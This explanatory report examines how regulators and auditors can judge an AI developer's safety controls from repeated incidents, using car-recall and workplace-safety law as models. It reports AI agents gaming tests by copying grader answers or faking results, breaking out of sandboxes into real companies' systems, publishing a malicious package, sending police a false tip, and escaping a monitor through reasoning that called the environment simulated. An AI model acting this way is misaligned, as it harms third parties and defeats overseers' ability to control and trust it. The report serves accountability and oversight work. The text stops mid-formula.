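# What repeated incidents reveal about an AI developer's safety processes

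## Incidents, defects and the processes meant to prevent them

A behavioral incident is an event in which an AI model acts against its instructions, its developer's stated rules or the law, and harms someone or could have. For example, an AI agent might delete a customer database when a user asked it only to tidy a folder. When models from the same developer misbehave in similar ways more than once, a regulator, auditor, investigator or board member has to judge whether such incidents are to be expected from a difficult technology or whether the rules and checks meant to prevent them are not working. Regulators of cars, drugs, nuclear plants and workplaces have faced the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

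### The basic terms

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI agent issues a command to delete a database and an expired password happens to stop it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents alongside events that did harm. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (2015), does the same and urges employers to investigate both, since often only luck separates them.

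A defect is a condition of a product that exists before anything goes wrong. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), treats a problem as a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* counts a sticking accelerator as a safety defect but not a faulty radio. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish a flaw in an AI system, which is a condition, from an incident, which is an event. Flaws in AI models meet the "group" part of NHTSA's definition almost automatically, because every copy of a released model has the same learned parameters and therefore the same flaws.

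A violation is a breach of a legal duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, a US carmaker must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. If the carmaker waits a month, it commits a violation even if the defect causes no crashes.

The root cause is the condition which, if removed, would have prevented the incident and others like it. If a worker loses a finger to an unguarded table saw, the exposed blade is the immediate cause, but the root cause may be that supervisors let damaged guards go unrepaired to keep production moving. A corrective action is a change made after an incident to stop it from happening again. Repairing the guard on that one saw is a corrective action, but a maintenance schedule with a named person responsible for it would address the root cause. A joint fact sheet from OSHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency warns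 that repairing only the immediate cause may leave part of the problem in place, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA fact sheet focuses on root cause analysis*.

Internal control is an auditing term. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as a system of rules, processes and procedures that an organization sets up to run efficiently, report accurately and comply with the law. For an AI developer, an internal control is any rule, check, monitor or review that prevents, detects or stops misbehavior. For example, a developer might require a second engineer to confirm that a test machine has no internet connection before the test begins.

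### Controls from training to release

On its own, a language model only takes in text and returns text. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating* that a surrounding program, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the model's output contains no more tool calls. The model and harness together make an agent.

Developers usually begin by training a model to predict text from a very large collection. They then use reinforcement learning, setting tasks and strengthening whatever behavior earns a reward. A coding task typically consists of a snapshot of a real software project, a description of something to fix, and hidden tests that the model must pass to earn the reward. Because no human has to judge the answers, the method scales. The control at this stage is checking that each task rewards what its builders meant it to reward,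 which is easy to get wrong. Builders often copy a whole project and wind it back to an earlier date. If they do this carelessly, the later, corrected version stays in the project's stored history, where an agent can find it.

Testing takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Gui ran each agent in a disposable container with no administrator rights, no network access and no permission to change files. Other controls include recording what the agent does and keeping the grader out of its reach. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, logged every command and every file read or written, and graded the results outside the sandbox.

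Before a model is released, people in the company review the test results and decide whether it is fit for release. The control is that these reviewers have the authority to block it, preferably by applying thresholds the company set before it saw the results. Staff may use the model internally well before this review, so some of the exposure comes earlier.

After release, the developer monitors the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Fast automated filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews are meant to catch failures that the real-time checks missed. These layers have gaps, and the paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the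 incidents.

Because the controls overlap, an incident that reaches the outside world has often got past more than one of them. For example, if an agent leaves its sandbox and works on a third party's server for a week, the sandbox failed to contain it and someone also failed to read the log.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward in training or testing without doing the task as intended. A reward only roughly captures the real goal, and training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution.

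Thaman gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that had shortcuts available. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which would take about eight tool calls without a shortcut. An agent running OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found a grader's file that held the answers, and copied them out in two calls. Another task was to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model in five steps. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions. The script checked only that a model file existed and that a report contained three numbers. The agent submitted an empty model file and made up the numbers.

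Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering success on the tasks.

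Researchers disagree about what causes reward hacking, which affects what an assessor can infer from it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats it as a structural consequence of optimizing imperfect measures with capable models, rather than a product of particular training choices. On that view, finding it in a developer's model is weak evidence about that developer. Gui, who saw nearly every tested model hunt for answers in a sandbox built to contain none, considers it a shortcut that models learn from training tasks that leak the answer. If so, a careful developer could presumably do something about it. Thaman's figures are consistent with both views. Exploits turned up in models from several developers, but the rate varied greatly with the training and the test environment, which developers control. The mere presence of reward hacking therefore proves little about a company's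 process, but a high rate that persists after the company has learned of it is harder to excuse.

### How an ordinary recall runs

A recall is a formal duty to remedy a defect in products already in use. The American car recall is a well-documented example. According to Safe Home Alabama, a state website, NHTSA's position is that a safety defect "governed by software" requires a recall and a free repair, just as a mechanical defect does.

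Most recalls start when a manufacturer's own tests or field reports turn up a problem. Others start with complaints from drivers. To tell isolated reports from a trend, NHTSA staff compare the number and severity of complaints with how many of the vehicles exist and how long they have been on the road, so no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. If they suspect a trend, investigators ask the manufacturer for data on crashes, injuries, warranty claims and part sales. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for a full engineering analysis. If a panel of agency experts then agrees that the defect warrants a recall, NHTSA requests one by letter. It can then order a recall, but the manufacturer may contest the order in federal court, where the agency carries the burden of proof.

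The five-day reporting deadline comes from NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The manufacturer's report must identify the affected vehicles, explain how they differ from similar ones outside the recall, estimate what share have the defect, and describe the planned remedy. It must also include a chronology of the events that led to the decision, with the dates when warranty claims and field reports were received. The chronology is evidence about the company as well as the product, because a reader can see how long the company had warnings before it acted.

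Under the rules in NHTSA (2022), the manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days of that report, and send a second notice later if the remedy was not ready. The manufacturer then repairs the vehicle free of charge, replaces it, or refunds the price less depreciation. It also files quarterly reports. If too few owners bring their vehicles in, NHTSA can require another round of letters. If the remedy looks inadequate, NHTSA can investigate the recall, which may lead to a wider recall or a different repair.

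### A flaw, a weak process and blame

The claims that a model is flawed, that its developer's process is weak and that the developer is to blame each need their own evidence. People will often make all three together after an incident, such as an AI agent under test reaching the open internet and logging in to a stranger's server.

Engineers can test whether the model, which is the product, has a flaw by recreating the situation many times and measuring how often the behavior recurs.

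Whether the process is weak depends on its controls, including who checked the network settings, whether anyone read the alerts, and what the company did after earlier near misses. OSHA's questions about whether the table saw had a guard and, if the guard was broken, why nobody had fixed it also apply here. OSHA's *Incident Investigation* adds that investigators should ask why a shortcoming existed and why nobody had dealt with it before.

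Blame depends on what the law or the company's own commitments required, what its managers knew or should have known, and what they decided. Controls can be poor because a company is young and inexperienced, and a company with excellent controls can still be at fault for one reckless order to bypass them.

Comments on the breakouts from test environments in the summer of 2026 show how easily people can seem to disagree when they are discussing different things. In Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), the Oxford researcher Andrew Soltan stressed that the company had deliberately switched off the safety guardrails and that this was no case of an AI "going rogue on its own". In the view of Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, the company had failed to contain its own test, and a third party bore the consequences. Soltan was talking about the model and Gkoutzis about the company, so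 both can be right.

OSHA warns that an investigation aimed at finding fault will stop short of the root causes, partly because people who fear punishment stop talking. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and note that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages the reports that learning depends on. An assessor of an AI developer will often need to determine both cause and fault, and does better to establish the cause first.

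A single incident rarely shows that a process is weak, because sound controls also fail. Graduate School USA's *Understanding Internal Control Standards in Federal Government* teaches trainee auditors that controls offer reasonable assurance, never absolute assurance. A series of incidents is stronger evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one developer in ten has weak controls, and that weak controls let an agent escape in 60% of quarters, while sound controls do so in 20%. The odds that a given developer's controls are weak start at 1 to 9. A quarter with an escape triples them to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance, which justifies a closer look but not much more. After three such quarters in a row, the odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

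The calculation assumes that quarters are independent and equally busy, which real quarters are not. A developer that triples its testing will see more escapes even if its controls stay the same. The calculation also leaves out what the developer did between incidents, which is often the best evidence in a series. After the first escape, the company knows about the gap. If it announces that engineers now check the connection of every test machine, and four months later an agent gets out through a connection nobody checked, the new escape is evidence that the corrective action failed, which a first incident cannot provide.

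These questions became pressing in 2026 because many disclosures came close together. By early August, Xinhua reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems during testing. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior, most with no known real-world harm. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehavior would produce a total that large. Outsiders had few ways to check for themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the same month, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the firms that agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. It recommends that mandatory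 reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

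## Deciding whether two incidents are the same failure

A series of incidents is evidence about a developer's controls only if the incidents have something relevant in common. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring AI failure should count as one incident or many. This is hard to decide partly because "the same failure" can mean the same model behavior, the same technical cause, or the same failed control at the developer. Two incidents often match in only one of these ways, and an assessor can draw different conclusions from each kind of match.

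### Behavior, cause and control

Two incidents match on behavior when the model did the same kind of thing, such as deleting data it had no permission to delete. Outsiders can often check this because they can see the result. A match shows that the developer had reason to expect the second incident, but not that it handled the first one badly, since an unrelated bug could cause a second deletion even after a competent repair.

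Two incidents share a cause when the same technical condition produced both, for example a script that gives the agent the wrong folder. If that condition recurs after the developer announced a repair, either the repair did not work or engineers fixed one copy of the fault and left others in place. Establishing the cause usually requires the developer's logs and code.

Two incidents match on control when the same internal control should have stopped both and did not. Suppose one agent deletes a database and another emails customer records to a stranger. The bugs are unrelated, but both times staff had given the agent administrator rights without the approval that company policy requires. An assessor who compared only behavior and cause would treat these as separate failures. This kind of match is the most direct evidence about the developer's process.

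*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides three categories for comparing the causes of incidents. System factors stay the same across uses of the agent. They include its training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) and the code surrounding the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

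Because incidents result from a chain of causes, two incidents can share one cause and differ in another. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. An agent might read a web page with such instructions and send a user's private data to a third party. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to screen incoming text is a system factor. If another page causes the same kind of leak a month later, only the contextual factor has changed. A developer that reported only the page could call every such incident new.

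Ezell and colleagues took their approach from the study of human error. Aviation investigators, for instance, sort causes into four levels, from the unsafe act up through supervision to the organization. The three categories for AI agents don't include a separate one for supervision or management, so an assessor who wants to compare controls has to add it. Public databases rarely show whether two incidents are the same failure, because reports are voluntary and usually omit sensitive evidence such as the agent's written reasoning. The databases also sort incidents in different ways. Sidhu and colleagues note that some classification schemes go by the cause of a failure and others by the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several schemes but has applied none of them to all its entries.

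### Where workplace safety law draws the line

US workplace safety law defines when a violation counts as a repeat. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency can cite an employer for a repeated violation if it has cited that employer before for the same or a "substantially similar" condition or hazard. The earlier citation must have become final before the new violation, either because the employer did not contest it or through a settlement or ruling. Repeated violations carry a much higher maximum penalty.

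Breaking the same rule twice usually counts as a repeat violation, but not always. In one example from OSHA's manual, the agency cites an employer under a general rule on protective equipment because workers lack safety-toe footwear. Inspectors later find workers at the same site without hard hats. This breaks the same rule but isn't a repeat, because the hazards differ. Violations of two different rules can count as a repeat if the hazards are alike. The two violations need not occur at the same workplace or under the same supervisor.

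OSHA generally looks back five years, counting from the date the earlier citation became final or the final date for correcting the hazard, whichever is later. A violation that occurs within five years of the final order also counts. The five-year period is OSHA policy and is not in the statute. In *Triumph Constr. Corp. v. Sec'y of Labor* (2d Cir. 2018), a New York contractor was cited after a trench collapsed on a worker in 2014. It argued that its citations from 2009 and 2011 were too old to count because OSHA's policy at the time set a three-year period. The Second Circuit held that the OSHA manual containing this policy guides the agency's staff but does not bind the agency. The court added that this was the contractor's third such violation in six years.

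OSHA also distinguishes a repeat violation, where the employer corrected the hazard and it came back, from a failure to abate, where the employer never corrected it. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the difference between a flaw that returned with a later update and one that engineers never removed.

In *Caterpillar, Inc. v. Herman*, federal appeals judge Posner (1998) clearly explains why similarity matters. OSHA had cited Caterpillar in 1991 over a metal-working press with no guard to keep the operator's hands out. In 1993 inspectors found a larger press with an electric eye that stopped the machine if a hand crossed its beam. Some operators had used mirrors to bypass the eye, and their supervisors had gone along with it. Caterpillar argued that a missing guard was different from a disabled sensor.

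Posner agreed with Caterpillar that a large company, with hundreds or thousands of dangerous machines, will have more violations than a small one even if it is just as careful. If all barrier failures counted as similar, large companies would be repeat offenders just because of their size. The law therefore has to define similarity narrowly enough that the first citation warned the employer to take steps against the second violation. Caterpillar still lost, because guards and electric eyes are interchangeable ways of protecting hands, and a company cited for one unprotected press should have been watching the others. Posner could imagine a better defense, that operators can disable a light beam more easily than a steel guard, so the first citation gave no warning of this danger. But the court could not weigh that argument because Caterpillar had never explained how the first press came to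 lack its guard.

OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, decided a case on the other side, *Secretary of Labor v. Angelica Textile Services, Inc* (2018). Angelica ran industrial laundries with washing machines large enough for a person to stand in. OSHA had cited its New Jersey plant for sending workers into the machines without testing the air, training them or planning for a rescue. The company then wrote detailed procedures. In 2008 inspectors at a New York plant found gaps in those procedures, such as not giving the number and locations of the valves to lock. Angelica had broken the same rules again, but two of the three commissioners found no repeat violation, because they saw the earlier violations as an almost complete failure to comply and the later ones as isolated defects in a working program.

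The third commissioner objected that the majority had relied on the employer's efforts, which in her view matter only to whether a violation is willful. Angelica then went bankrupt, and an appeals court dismissed the case as moot and vacated the decision, according to OSHRC's *Commission Issues Dismissal Order in Angelica Textile Services, Inc*. The ruling is therefore an illustration and not a precedent, although the commission had also declined to classify a violation as a repeat in 2004, in a case against a trucking company where the facts of the two violations were very different. Whichever side was right about the law, the facts the majority relied on are useful for judging a developer's process, because a developer that built a control after the first incident and later found a gap in it has done better than one that built nothing.

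A company's safety violations can count as repeats even when they involve different equipment. Clement (2023), in *Darling Ingredients, Incorporated v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, upheld a repeat citation after steam burst from a clogged machine at a Mississippi chicken-rendering plant and killed two workers. The written safety procedure told them to relieve the internal pressure but did not explain how. OSHA had cited the company for the same violations at an Idaho plant months earlier, and for inadequate written procedures at a Tampa plant the year before that. According to *Darling v. OSHA*, a summary by the law firm Whitcomb Law, the court considered the hazard of uncontrolled energy substantially the same even though the machines differed. The closest AI equivalent is a developer that has incidents with different models after testing them all with the same inadequate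 procedure.

### What is different about AI

AI developers replace their models within months. xAI, for example, released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. A developer may therefore truthfully say that the model in the first incident no longer exists. The change of model matters if the cause lay in the old model's training, but much less if it lay in a system prompt, test environment or review procedure that the new model inherited.

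The speed of replacement also makes OSHA's requirement of a final order a poor fit for AI. In the Triumph case, nearly 26 months passed between the trench collapse and the final order. An AI developer could have several similar incidents in that time, and none would formally count as a repeat. Posner's idea of notice fits better. An assessor can date notice from the day the developer learned enough about an incident to know what needed fixing, and the developer's own reports will often show when that was.

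One flaw in training can also produce several behaviors. Ezell and colleagues describe how users may reward answers that are agreeable rather than correct. A model trained on that feedback may learn to flatter users and also to manipulate them. Incident reports about flattery and manipulation would look unrelated, even though both behaviors came from the same feedback. Sometimes the developer cannot readily identify the cause either. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

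Incidents that look the same can have different causes. An agent may reveal private information because a hostile web page redirected it, because its operator gave it access to far more files than the task needed, or because the model memorized the information in training. Fixing one of these causes leaves the others in place. A second leak soon after a fix may therefore be a new problem, and an assessor needs to know its cause before concluding that the fix failed.

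### The Grok incidents

Grok, xAI's chatbot, also replies to users on the social network X. Four Grok episodes between February 2025 and January 2026 illustrate the comparisons. The table lists the causes and fixes as xAI or its leaders publicly stated them.

| When | What Grok did | Stated cause | Promised fix | Match with earlier rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the system prompt without asking for approval | Reverse the change | – |
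| May 14, 2025 | Brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorized change to the system prompt got around the review process | Publish the prompts, prevent unreviewed changes, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team | Cause and control, with February |
| July 7–8, 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update brought back obsolete instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts | Remove the old code, restructure the system, publish the new prompt | Control, with May; behavior and cause in part |
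| Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Turned photos of real people, including minors, into sexualized images | No detailed technical account; Musk pointed to users' requests and adversarial prompts | Limit image tools on X to paying users, then block edits that put real people in revealing clothing | No specific match |

On Posner's reasoning, the May incident is a repeat of the February one, even though Grok behaved differently. In February it suppressed criticism of two men, and in May it raised a conspiracy theory in a conversation about something else. Both times, someone at the company changed Grok's standing instructions without the approval the company expected, so the cause and the failed control were the same. xAI knew after February that this could happen, and a rule that nobody could change the live prompt alone would have addressed both incidents.

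The July incident is harder to classify. Ezell and colleagues put the May change under system prompts and list surrounding code as a separate category, and xAI attributed the July incident to code. xAI also did not say that anyone had bypassed a review. July does not match May if the control that failed is the rule about who may edit the prompt, but it does if the control is testing how Grok will behave after its instructions change. The second description fits better, because May had shown that a few lines of new instructions could change Grok's public replies within hours. That was reason enough to test every change in instructions before release, whichever way it reached the model. Monitoring also failed. xAI had promised a round-the-clock team in May, but by its own account the faulty update was live for 16 hours in July.

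xAI's account of the July incident may also be incomplete. Days before the incident, the company had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on July 8. If that line contributed, part of the cause was a deliberate decision, which a better review of unauthorized edits would not have caught. An assessor should test a developer's stated cause before using it to compare incidents, because the choice of cause can determine whether they count as the same failure.

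The image episode does not belong in this series. Grok did what users asked, through a feature the company had released on purpose, and no stray instruction was involved. The description "xAI failed to test properly" is too broad to link all four cases, as "any barrier failure" was for Caterpillar, because it would match almost any incident at any developer. The Grok account told users in early January that there had been lapses in safeguards, but the chatbot writes that account's replies, so they are poor evidence of what xAI's engineers had found.

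The image episode had its own precursors. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were getting Grok to undress women in photos posted on X. In August, a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Both match the later episode in behavior, and they gave xAI notice months in advance. After the company announced restrictions in January 2026, Reuters reporters could still obtain sexualized images of people they had described as not consenting. In OSHA's terms, that is closer to a failure to abate than to a new repeat violation. The record therefore contains two series, one about changes to Grok's instructions and one about sexualized images. An assessor who compared the image episode only with the July incident would have treated it as the company's first of its kind.

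### Lumping and splitting

An assessor can make two opposite mistakes when comparing incidents. Lumping, or treating unlike events as one failure, makes a developer look worse than it is and can lead to the wrong remedy. Splitting, or treating one failure as several unrelated ones, makes each incident look like a first offense.

Rob Robinson (2026), who runs the publication ComplexDiscovery, argues against reading the sandbox incidents of summer 2026 as one escape repeated at four companies. He recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software vulnerability to get from a restricted environment to the internet. Incorrect settings had left Anthropic's and Meta's models connected to the internet during tests. Testers had given Moonshot's Kimi K3 access to GitHub, a site that hosts software, so that it could install packages, and it downloaded the answers to its test from there without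 escaping. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access and then recorded 19 unauthorized actions.

The differences affect which fixes would work. Checking the network settings before each test would have caught the open connections in the Anthropic and Meta cases. It would probably have missed OpenAI's problem, because that environment had no direct internet access to find. Robinson cites a law firm's alert that similarly warns that conflating such incidents could lead organizations to the wrong fixes.

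The argument is strong on causes but weaker on behavior and on the layer where the failures occurred. OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 broke different barriers, but both retrieved the answers to a test they were supposed to solve, so their behavior matches. Robinson also accepts that the failures all occurred in the same layer, the arrangements for testing models, and lists weak limits on outgoing connections and inadequate monitoring among the contributing problems. This overlap may justify an industry-wide standard for test environments, but it is too general to show that any one company failed to learn from an earlier incident, particularly as most of the events took place at different companies.

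Splitting is easier for a developer, because it usually writes the first account of an incident and can choose the details. The explanations for Grok's incidents were an employee who skipped a step, an unauthorized modification and an upstream code path. All three may be accurate, but they make the incidents sound different from one another. To guard against this, an assessor can write down, from the first incident alone, what a competent developer should have changed afterwards. If that change would have prevented the second incident, the two match on control, even if the details differ. If the answer depends on facts that only the developer has, the assessor can disregard any distinction the developer has not supported, as Posner did with Caterpillar.

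Assessors can also split one failure into several by keeping a separate file for each developer. Irregular, a testing contractor, ran the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a second OpenAI incident unconnected with the vulnerability. Its spokesperson said that the Meta incident arose from the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The Anthropic and Meta incidents therefore match on cause, and also on control, because Irregular's check of its own settings should have prevented both. If both tests ran before anyone noticed the problem, Irregular could not have learned from one before running the other, and the incidents are one fault discovered twice. If the Meta test ran after the problem was noticed, Irregular repeated the failure, but a regulator looking only at Meta's record would see a first incident.

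## Counting incidents fairly

A developer's incident count rises when its controls get worse, but also when it runs more tests, searches its records harder or publishes more of what it finds. Regulators generally want developers to search harder and publish more. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a series of incidents that shows how much testing, searching and publishing can change the count.

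### Anthropic's cyber-evaluation incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests (stored records of what a model wrote and did) for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, the company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organizations.

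All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts they had no internet access, but the incorrect setting in Irregular's test environments had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, the model found the real company online and attacked it, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research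 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, the public count of these break-ins would probably have stayed at zero.

The count rose again in August. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Those tests contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked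 for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The count rose from zero to four in seven weeks, entirely because of a closer look at past events.

The search that missed the January incident did not include the relevant transcripts, so reviewing the included ones more carefully would not have helped. A search can also miss incidents in the transcripts it does include. Anthropic later tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The 481-million-transcript search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but the test shows that an automated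 reviewer may be worst at finding cases in which the model's reasoning justifies its actions.

An assessor can estimate what a search missed by having two teams search the same transcripts independently. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents and the other finds 25, with 10 in common. The second team caught half of what the first team found. If it also caught half of all the incidents, the true total is about 50, and the two teams together have found 35 of them. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same incidents, for example because they use the same model as a reviewer. It also covers only the transcripts the teams received.

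### Choosing the unit and the denominator

Anthropic counts four incidents. It could just as accurately have counted seven runs, because the Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs. It could also have counted one failure, since in every case a test environment from the same contractor had internet access that neither company knew about. Runs are the right unit for measuring how often a model behaves in a certain way. The single failure is a better unit for judging controls, though it lasted from January to July, and a check before any of the tests in between could have ended it.

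None of these units reflects severity. The research model that stopped by itself counts as much as Mythos 5, which tried to find money for a phone number so it could open the email account it needed to publish its package.

The denominator makes an even larger difference. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, which looks nearly 3,000 times better, although the models and the controls are the same. The larger pool is a poor measure of exposure because an incident of this kind could hardly have happened in most of its transcripts. The first pass flagged only about 2% of them for signs of internet access, and many of the tests had nothing to do with hacking. A developer can always lower its rate by adding harmless activity to the denominator.

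The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the most useful denominator would be the number of runs that both had a live connection and instructed the model to attack something. Run length also matters. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an agent that works for a day has far more chances to do damage than one that works for two minutes. For a similar reason, NHTSA considers how long vehicles have been on the road as well as how many there are. As agents take on longer tasks, incidents per run can rise even if incidents per hour do not.

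Counts this small are also noisy. If two developers with the same controls and the same exposure have four incidents between them, chance alone will split those incidents 3 to 1 or more unevenly about 62% of the time. A league table that ranked the developer with three incidents below the developer with one would mostly reflect chance.

### When incidents happened, surfaced and became public

Each incident has a date when it occurred, a date when someone discovered it and a date when the public learned of it. News coverage follows the date of disclosure, which is the least useful of the three for judging how well a developer's controls were working at any given time.

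For example, Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), described four more kinds of behavior. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

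Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the tip to July 18 and its discovery in Anthropic's test logs to September 28.

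| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | January 2026 | August | September 9 |
| Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April 2026 or later | July 24 | July 30 |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 9 |

Anthropic discovered and disclosed other incidents before the one that happened first. This matters most when a fix comes after an incident happens but before it is disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, announced a new classifier that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Nine days later the company disclosed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened about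 seven months before the fix was announced. Someone who went by the dates of the announcements could easily conclude that the fix had already failed. The police tip also predates the announcement, and it came from a test that deliberately sent the model to live websites, whereas the classifier was meant to catch unexpected connections.

The opposite mistake is to treat a quiet period after a fix as proof that the fix works. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip and about seven months to discover the January break-in. With such delays, an October count of September's incidents is likely to be incomplete. A fairer comparison would allow the same time for discovery after each month, for example by comparing the March incidents known by the end of June with the September incidents known by the end of December.

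The time from occurrence to discovery reflects the developer's monitoring, and the time from discovery to disclosure reflects its willingness and ability to report. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. But by Novaknown's dates, only 11 days passed between discovery and public disclosure. The criticism is fair, but most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice the tip. Anthropic announced the break-ins in July, six days after discovering them, but the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

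Posner's reasoning suggests that an incident is a repeat when an earlier one has put the company on notice, so the date of discovery also determines whether any of the four break-ins qualifies. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and discovered the first break-in the next day, so all four happened before it knew of any. They share a cause, but none shows that the company ignored an earlier one. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports on previous models had described milder forms of the same recklessness, so it had some notice of the behavior, though not of the open connection.

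Anthropic said on September 9 that its large search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". The police tip disclosed in October is consistent with that statement, because Anthropic ranks it well below the break-ins, but it shows that the statement did not rule out less severe incidents. A count of incidents always depends on a severity threshold, so two developers with different thresholds will report different numbers for the same conduct.

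### An illustrative calculation

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much exposure and reporting can change what a count means. Suppose a developer with a strong process averages 0.5 incidents a year and one with a weak process averages 2. Before seeing any record, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer's process is weak. That developer then has three incidents in a year.

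If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A strong developer then has a 1.3% chance of exactly three incidents in a year, and a weak one has an 18% chance, so three incidents are about 14 times as likely under a weak process. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds of weakness, 1 to 4, by this ratio. The result is odds of about 3.6 to 1, or a 78% probability that the developer is weak.

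The general formula is:

odds after = odds before × (w ÷ s)^k × e^−(w − s)

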